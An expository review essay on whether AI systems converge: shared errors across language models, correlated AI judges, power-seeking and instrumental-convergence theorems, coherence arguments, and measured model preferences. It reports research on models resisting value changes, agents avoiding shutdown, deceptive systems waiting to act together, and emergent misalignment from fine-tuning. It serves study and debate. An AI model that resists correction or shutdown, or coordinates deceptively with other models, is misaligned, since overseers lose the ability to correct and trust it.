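where P is what the system predicts and V is how much it values each outcome. Two systems can have exactly the same P and opposite V. A burglar and a security guard may agree that the back window is the weakest point of a building, and the burglar climbs through it while the guard locks it. Similarly, developers could take two copies of one language model and reward one for deceiving people and the other for exposing deception. Both would need an accurate representation of what people believe.

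Goals can still influence representations, because training does little to make a network encode details that don't affect its reward. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one narrow purpose might never converge, since a shortcut may serve that purpose better than a full model of reality. Very different representations could therefore be a sign that two systems learned to do different things, but similar representations don't show that the systems have the same goals.

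## Do AI models from different makers make the same mistakes?

Models with similar representations can still give different answers, so researchers measure behaviour separately. They have repeatedly found that models from different companies give the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. It is less clear how much of this overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from questions that would mislead almost anyone.

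### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor measure because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must both be right on at least 80% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

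CAPA = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. It is the probability, averaged over all questions, that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns. C is the agreement we would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For questions with m options,

C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option, assuming that all wrong options are equally likely.

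For two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 0.813. If they agree on 81.3% of the questions, their CAPA is zero. If they agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.087 / 0.187, or 0.46. Two models that are each 50% accurate have a C of only 0.333, so if they agree on 70% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.55, which makes them more alike than the accurate pair that agrees on 90%.

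### Shared errors and capability

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to the answers that 130 models from a public leaderboard gave to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. A preliminary check suggested that switching architectures, for example to Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more varied.

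*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure: how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing an architecture added about 8 percentage points to a pair of models' agreement, and coming from the same company added about 7. Pairs of more accurate models still shared more errors after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

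Shared errors matter when models check one another's work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models acting as judges, which choose the better of two answers. On one standard test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model. If every pair among six judges had a correlation of 0.42, the six would provide about as much information as 1.9 independent judges, by the formula for correlated cases, n / (1 + (n − 1)d), where n is the number of judges and d is the correlation. On a second test, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and Google's Gemini models shared errors about as much as the open-weight judges did. The experiment doesn't identify the cause.

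AI models used as judges also give higher marks to models like themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers without seeing the correct ones. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across all nine judges, models whose errors were more like the judge's own got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

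### Stories, slogans and metaphors

Many requests have no single right answer, so researchers have to compare what the models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They turned each answer into an embedding and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used several identical phrases to advertise a phone case.

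Answers to different requests typically have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues give that figure to illustrate the scale, not as a matched baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in the original answers. They paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, roughly the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

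Some excess similarity remains, since 61% of pairs in one of the original experiments had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But that experiment compared repeated answers from the same model, so it doesn't measure excess similarity between models from different companies.

The models' ideas show clearer evidence of concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models, and found that 90% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers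 were much more alike.

Models can give more varied answers than they do by default if the request is worded differently. Asking for a metaphor from "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery", or telling the model to avoid what most models would write, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

### Forecasts of real events

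Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and all three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

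Some of the questions had closed as early as 2019, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This filter can miss questions whose answers only one or two of the models saw in training.

A more serious problem is that both errors are measured against the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people write down random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions turn out "yes". The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the three models think alike. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human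 forecasters, but takes those figures from earlier research. A fair test would calculate the errors of people and models in the same way on the same questions.

### The choice of baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more generally that agreement is excessive only relative to a baseline, which researchers have to choose. CAPA allows for each model's accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question. Suppose 80% of the questions are easy and two models always get them right, while each model has an independent 50% chance on each of the others. Both are 90% accurate overall. With four options per question, they agree on 86.7% of the questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.29, even though one model's success on a hard question doesn't help predict the other's.

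Jo and colleagues therefore used a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every model together. In its simplest form,

P(model j is right on question i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for wrong answers that tempt many models. When they applied it to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

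This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates what is difficult from the models' own answers. If every model gives the same wrong answer, the method counts that answer as tempting. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, although those models probably share much of their design and data. The excess agreement among OpenAI's models appeared only after they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. A single unusual model can affect the results too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that it depended on one small Llama model.

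The right baseline depends on what we want to know. Someone who relies on a panel of models to catch mistakes should care about all shared errors, because the panel will miss any mistake that every model makes, whatever the reason. Someone who wants to know whether the models have converged needs to separate errors caused by hard questions from errors caused by similarities between the models, which isn't possible from leaderboards alone. Human answers could help. If people also choose the same wrong option, the question is probably misleading, whereas an error that only models make suggests that they have something in common.

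### Predicting which models fail together

In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the way two models write predicts whether they will fail together on other tasks. They measured the difference between two texts, x and y, by compressing them:

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

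where C is the length of a text after compression and xy is the two texts joined together. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is 300 / 500, or 0.6. Texts that share more patterns compress better together, so their distance is smaller. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came merely from how often each text used each character.

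They calculated these distances from the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and compared them with the models' shared errors on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. After they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval included zero on six. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar.

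Similarity of meaning, which the Hivemind study measured, did not predict shared errors once Tieman and Markou accounted for accuracy. Two models that both compare time to a river may make different mistakes in mathematics. Tieman and Markou's baseline also accounts for tempting wrong answers, which partly addresses the objection from Jo and colleagues, but it doesn't fully account for differences in difficulty. A correlation of about −0.2 could help someone choose a second model to check the first, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

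### Why models share errors

Researchers have proposed four main causes, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

Developers train their models on overlapping parts of the internet, so the training data contains the same misconceptions and popular metaphors. This would explain why a new architecture makes little difference. Spiro suggests this explanation, as do Jiang and colleagues, but neither study tests it.

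**Similar feedback training.** In post-training, developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly, and raters at different companies may prefer similar answers. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review earlier research in *Narrowing the Horizon* and conclude that post-training is the factor studies most consistently identify as reducing variety in a model's output. Some of this reduction is intentional, since a model that gives fewer wrong or abusive answers has fewer ways to respond. It doesn't necessarily make different companies' models more alike, because each company's post-training could narrow its model in a different direction.

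**Training on other models' output.** A student model can copy its teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. Peter and colleagues report that training on synthetic text worsens the loss of variety. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything else. They trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

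The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher. Subliminal learning could therefore make models with a common ancestor more alike, including the many built from the same open-weight model. It doesn't explain well why models that different companies train from scratch are similar, although those models can still pick up one another's visible habits from text on the web.

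**Falling variance between training runs.** If developers train the same network many times with different random starting weights or samples of data, its average squared error has three parts:

error = (average prediction − truth)² + variance + noise

Variance measures how much a network's predictions differ between training runs. In 2020, Zitong Yang and colleagues found that as image networks become wider, the variance first rises and then falls. Wide networks therefore give more similar predictions from run to run, but if the average prediction is wrong, nearly all the runs will be wrong in the same way.

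This argument applies to repeated runs of one design on similar data, so it can explain similarity between different companies' models only if their designs and data are already close. Yang and colleagues also found that making networks deeper increased the variance, so larger networks aren't always more consistent. Models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random choices during the final stage of training. All of them scored about 84% on the standard test, but between 0% and 66% on sentences that swapped the subject and object.

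### Shared algorithms in a hiring market

Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgments could affect job applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected if only five or six firms chose at random.

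The 20% figure combines correct and incorrect agreement, so it doesn't measure how many applicants were shut out by shared errors. Even firms that judged perfectly would all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject everyone else. Two members of the team, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, had argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers can choose the one they like best.

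Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can collectively make worse hires than before when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment and every firm has good reason to adopt it.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, and one applicant is a star. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. Each firm can use its own evaluator, who puts the star first 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the other firm's evaluator. Or both firms can use an algorithm that puts the star first 70% of the time but gives them the same list. If a list doesn't put the star first, its order is otherwise random.

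With separate evaluators, the firm that chooses first hires the star 60% of the time. If it fails, the other firm's evaluator picks the star 70% of the time, because only two applicants are left. One of the firms gets the star in 88% of cases (60% + 40% × 70%). With the shared algorithm, the first firm hires the star 70% of the time. If it fails, the second firm uses the same faulty list, on which the star is next only half the time, so one of the firms gets the star in 85% of cases (70% + 30% × 50%).

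Each firm is more likely to get the star with the algorithm, whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the star 42.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its evaluator. If the rival uses an evaluator, a firm gets the star 50.5% of the time with the algorithm and 44% with its evaluator. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and get the star 42.5% of the time each, though each would get it 44% of the time if both used evaluators.

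The loss depends on the example's numbers, and an algorithm that put the star first more than 76% of the time would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither result covers settings where one shared failure does far more harm than many separate ones.

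## Would advanced AI systems share goals whatever their design?

Two systems that give the same answers may still have different goals. Some researchers nevertheless expect advanced AI systems to have similar goals however people build them. Those shared goals could be ends in themselves or only means to different ends. A cancer charity and an arms manufacturer, for example, both want money but for different purposes. Researchers have developed the case for shared means much further than the case for shared ends.

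### Instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro called the tendencies drives, though designers don't have to build them in. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can't calculate any more once someone switches it off. If it can work that out, it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

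Bostrom named this idea instrumental convergence in the paper that set out the orthogonality thesis. He listed five means that would help with a wide range of goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If a capable mind could have almost any final goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, we can't predict that goal, but we might still predict some of the mind's behaviour from instrumental convergence.

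### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this idea mathematically. A small example shows how their proof works. A robot at a fork can go left and switch off for good, or go right and choose to stay in either a library or a garden. The robot maximizes its long-run average reward, so its best choice depends only on which of the three final states has the highest reward.

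If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the three states. Going left is best in the two cases where "off" has the 3, and going right is best in the other four. Going right is best in more assignments whatever the particular numbers, because swapping the rewards of "off" and the library turns any assignment that makes left best into one that makes right best. The reverse isn't always true, since right stays best after the swap when the garden has the highest reward. With 999 alternatives to being switched off, only one assignment in 1,000 would make "off" the best choice.

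Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)] over reward functions

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from there on, and γ is the discount factor. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room where the robot chooses between the library and the garden has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions make it best for the player to stay alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

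The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the agent always acts optimally, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. If the robot cared only about its next reward, and all rewards came from the same distribution, left and right would be equally likely to be best. Gaining power can also require a detour that isn't worthwhile for most goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

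*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, meaning agents that would pursue different outcomes if someone changed a setting such as their goal. These include any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

Neither result shows which goals developers will produce. "Most reward functions" means most ways of reassigning the rewards, each counted once, so the theorem has the same weakness as other counting arguments. Developers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and a trained system may not pursue the reward used to train it. The theorem is most useful as a warning that developers who want a far-sighted agent to accept being switched off probably have to arrange for that deliberately.

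### Gallow's reply

The robot cares only about where it ends up. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that an agent may also care about what it does on the way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia, who assigns a value to every way the world could go, including her own actions. He supposes these values are random and independent, with the same average, and asks what we could still predict about her choices.

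If Sia faces a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one gains her a fortune. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases.

- Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The effect can be modest. In one example with three actions, she chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the least predictable one about 29%.
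- She tends to keep her desires. Suppose that changing them would certainly lead her to choose outcome A, while keeping them would let her choose between A and B. She compares one future with the better of two others, so if the values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- She tends to choose actions that lead to more choices later. If she can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, she will let the first one go unless it is her favourite, which has a probability of 1/5.

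The last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires make her more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Gallow also distinguishes two claims that Bostrom treats as one: that something would help an agent achieve its goals, and that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt takes time and will probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a pint of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and acquire a power station. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Gallow concludes that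 the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it doesn't show catastrophe to be the default result of building a superintelligent system.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

But Gallow's random desires are stranger than any goal people are likely to give an AI. Each possible world gets an independent value, so knowing how much Sia values a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict how much Sia would value a world with a million and one. An agent like that has no general use for resources. Real goals are usually more regular. Someone who wants to cure diseases or increase sales would normally prefer more cures or more sales, and more money or computing power would help. Instrumental convergence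 is therefore most plausible for open-ended goals that an agent pursues over a long time, and least plausible for small tasks with a deadline, such as fetching milk.

### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Many arguments about advanced AI rely on the assumption that it will act as if it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted value of an action's outcomes. One reason to expect this is that agents with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off by their own standards.

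Suppose an agent prefers mushroom pizza to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom, and will pay $1 to swap a slice for one it prefers. It starts with mushroom and pays for pineapple, then for onion, and then for mushroom. It now has the same kind of slice it started with and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that ranks the three toppings in a consistent order can't lose money this way.

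Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents the money pump argument as one of several results that lead to the same requirements. It also points out that the argument doesn't favour any particular order. Three toppings can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking avoids the money pump. If capable agents did become coherent, their preferences would have the same form but could have very different content.

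In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that none of the results people cite shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing strategies that are worse than another available one. The well-known theorems assume, among other things, that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

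An agent with gaps in its preferences needn't be exploitable. Suppose it prefers a holiday in Rome with $100 to the same holiday without the money, but can't rank either against a holiday in Oslo. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between Rome alone and Oslo would prefer Rome once $100 was added. Someone might get the agent to swap Rome with $100 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome alone, leaving it $100 worse off. It can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up Rome with $100, it refuses Rome alone and keeps Oslo.

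In the discussion of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader wrote that the cited theorems are real and that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness. Another reader thought he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since Yudkowsky claims only that agents avoiding a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour can be described as having a matching kind of consistency. Both replies defend the theorems, but neither shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences has to fill them.

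Before Thornley's objection, Rohin Shah had argued that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches forever is coherent if it values twitching above everything else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards pursuing goals. This weaker claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require a theorem that every mind must become a utility maximiser. Developers have practical reasons to correct an agent that keeps undoing its own work, but less reason to remove gaps in its preferences that never cause a problem.

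### Would rational minds agree about morality?

Some philosophers think that rational minds would also converge on the same goals, because they would discover what is morally right. Immanuel Kant held that morality binds every rational being, human or not. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, minds with different origins could discover the same moral truths, just as we would expect them to agree on which numbers are prime.

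AI systems would share goals for this reason only if there are moral truths that don't depend on who is thinking about them, capable minds can discover those truths, and those minds act on what they discover. Each condition could fail on its own. Even if the first two hold, Bostrom's reasons for doubting that moral beliefs would be enough to motivate a mind apply.

In 2006, Sharon Street raised a difficulty for the first two conditions. Natural selection favoured our basic values, such as caring for our children, because they helped our ancestors reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. A defender of moral truth can reply that evolution also shaped our ability to count, and nobody doubts arithmetic for that reason. But evolution favoured counting correctly because it helps us survive. Someone who sees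 two lions enter a cave and one come out is safer for knowing that one is left. It is harder to explain why knowing an independent moral truth would have helped anyone survive.

If Street is right, a mind with a different history could start from different values and reason without error to different conclusions. Allan Gibbard's example is an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and is entirely consistent about it. People who believe in moral truth think he is making a mistake, but they have to explain the mistake without appealing to values he doesn't share.

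Agents may also behave morally because it serves their other goals. Two traders with nothing else in common both benefit from keeping their promises if they expect to deal with each other again. That would be convergence on means rather than goals, and it could end once one of them no longer needed the other.

The philosophical dispute is unresolved, so it gives no firm basis for predicting what AI systems will value. Moral agreement between today's language models wouldn't settle it, since these models learn from moral arguments people have written.

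### Measured preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what 23 language models value. They used 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility to each outcome so that

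P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models made choices that fitted such utilities better. The largest models had circular preferences, like those in the pizza example, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. On questions with free-form answers, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

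As the models improved, their fitted utilities also became more similar, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is responsible. The models shared some values that developers would not want. GPT-4o's choices, for instance, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Smaller models answered less consistently, which may explain some of this convergence. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.9. If half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If a tenth is noise, it will be 0.81. Part of the trend could therefore appear even if the underlying preferences were equally similar at every model size. Many of the comparisons may also have been easy, which would make the models look alike, just as easy exam questions do.

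The test also requires the model to answer "A" or "B", with no option for having no preference, so it isn't well suited to finding the gaps that Thornley describes.

The wording of a question can also change the result. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on moral dilemmas with four OpenAI models and several versions of each question. The original prompt named the dilemma instead of describing it, and asked "Should I pull the lever?", which invites a model to give cautious advice. With a version that avoided these problems, GPT-4o chose 99–100% of the time to sacrifice one person to save several, as the reasoning models did, so the original wording had hidden agreement between the models. The experiment didn't test the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured, but it shows why a ranking based on one form of question needs checking with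 other forms.

### Hard trade-offs

Models from different companies differ more when a request brings two good principles into conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set pairs of them against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve costs.

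Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Zhang and colleagues rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and measured the spread of the ratings. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models. Anthropic's Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini tended to prioritise emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models tended to prioritise efficiency. The pattern was less clear for other values, such as social equity. OpenAI's five models also often disagreed with one another, although OpenAI trains them to follow the same published guidelines.

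The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so the figure of 70,000 doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. A Claude model also wrote the rating scales and identified the values that distinguished the models, which could have influenced the finding about Claude. Still, the study shows that developers can give their models substantially different priorities despite similar architectures and overlapping data.

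The two studies are compatible. Models could agree that less poverty is better than more, as nearly all people do, and still disagree about how bluntly to answer a user. The studies also differed in what they measured, as Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare states of the world, while Zhang and colleagues looked at how models responded to requests.

### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

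A preference a model expresses in a forced choice may have no effect on anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first ranked each model's preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the rankings predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94%. Then, for a competition, they asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

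If the preferences worked as goals, the models should have written better when an outcome they favoured was at stake. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake chose the version written for the favoured one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could write better, since judges preferred the version written after a direct appeal to try hard 76.8% of the time. Quality fell when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, and judges preferred the version written for that cause to one written for no cause only 40.5% of the time.

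Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a model is motivated by what it chooses. But their experiment covers only the quality of short pieces of writing, and the result for harmful causes shows that consequences can matter. A model might also act on its preferences when it has to decide what to do rather than how well to do it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

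### Systems trained in other ways

All these measurements come from language models trained on human text and then given similar kinds of post-training. They can't show whether models become more alike because they are more capable or because they have absorbed more of the same material. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios it hadn't been trained on. If developers can change a model's preferences without making it less capable, capability alone doesn't determine those preferences.

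The same study found mixed evidence about means. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as Bostrom would predict, but also more opposed to gaining power by force, and their liking for other kinds of power didn't grow with size. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AIs that resist control, so even their opposition to having their values changed could be learned from human writing.

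Agents trained by trial and error in a simulator, without any human text, would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could give the agents different goals, put an off switch in their world, and see whether they learned to avoid being switched off when that would reduce their reward. They could then make the tasks shorter, or reward the agents for stopping on request, to find out how easily training removes the tendency.

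## Would similar designs make advanced AI more or less dangerous?

Nobody yet knows what goals advanced AI systems will have, but it matters whether they share the same goals. Researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what people want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. In 2020, Evan Hubinger argued that the advanced systems in use at any one time will probably either all be aligned or all be misaligned.

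Hubinger argued that training an advanced system would take far more computation than running it, so whoever trained one would have enough computing power to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a rival. Governments and companies that insisted on their own system would imitate the one that worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build its successors, or fine-tune it into them, and so pass on its faults. Less careful groups would eventually be able to build something similar, but Hubinger expected the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that the newcomers would pose little danger.

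He drew four conclusions:

- People with aligned AIs won't have to fight misaligned ones, because the two won't exist at the same time.
- AIs will find it easy to cooperate with one another, whether or not that is good for us.
- If the systems are deceptive, we probably won't get a warning, because they can all wait and then act together.
- The alignment of the first advanced system is critical even if progress is gradual, because later systems will share its flaws.

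### Same algorithms, different fine-tuning

Rohin Shah objected that Hubinger had moved from similarity in algorithms to similarity in alignment. Shah also expected AIs to share algorithms, but he expected developers to fine-tune them on very different data, and he thought alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. He still expected most systems to end up about equally aligned, but only because people would work to make each of them safe.

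Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough to do any of the tasks people want, fine-tuning only determines which one it does, so any wrong goals it already had would remain. He also expected separate training runs to produce similar wrong goals, because the same training process favours the same simple substitutes for what people want.

Developments so far have supported Hubinger's view on copying, since most leading open models share an architecture and many developers build on other people's weights. But several companies train leading models of their own, so the models in use aren't all copies of one system. Zhang and colleagues also found that those companies' models have different priorities, which fits Shah's view of fine-tuning.

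An experiment on fine-tuning counts more directly against Hubinger's answer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in a wide range of unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on one narrow task had therefore done much more than select a task.

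The cause of this effect gives Hubinger's view some support. Wang and colleagues traced it to internal representations associated with "evil" characters, which the models had learned in pretraining. Models that learned from similar text may all have such representations, so models that behave very differently today may still be vulnerable to the same fine-tuning mistake.

Shah also doubted that similar AIs would cooperate easily. People have very similar brains and still go to war. Even identical copies can conflict if their goals refer to themselves or their owners, as when two copies of an assistant each try to get their own user the last seat on a flight. Hubinger accepted that such conflicts could happen but expected them to be less dangerous than a conflict between people and a misaligned AI. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that AIs with similar architectures may be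 better at checking one another's intentions, which would make both their promises and their threats more believable.

### Ten designs with the same chance of a flaw

Suppose developers build ten advanced systems, and each has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, such as a willingness to deceive its users. On average, one of the ten is flawed, however similar they are. Similarity affects only whether the flaws occur together.

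If the flaws are independent,

P(at least one system is flawed) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

P(all ten are flawed) = 0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If the systems are copies of one design, they are all flawed or all sound, so both probabilities are 10%.

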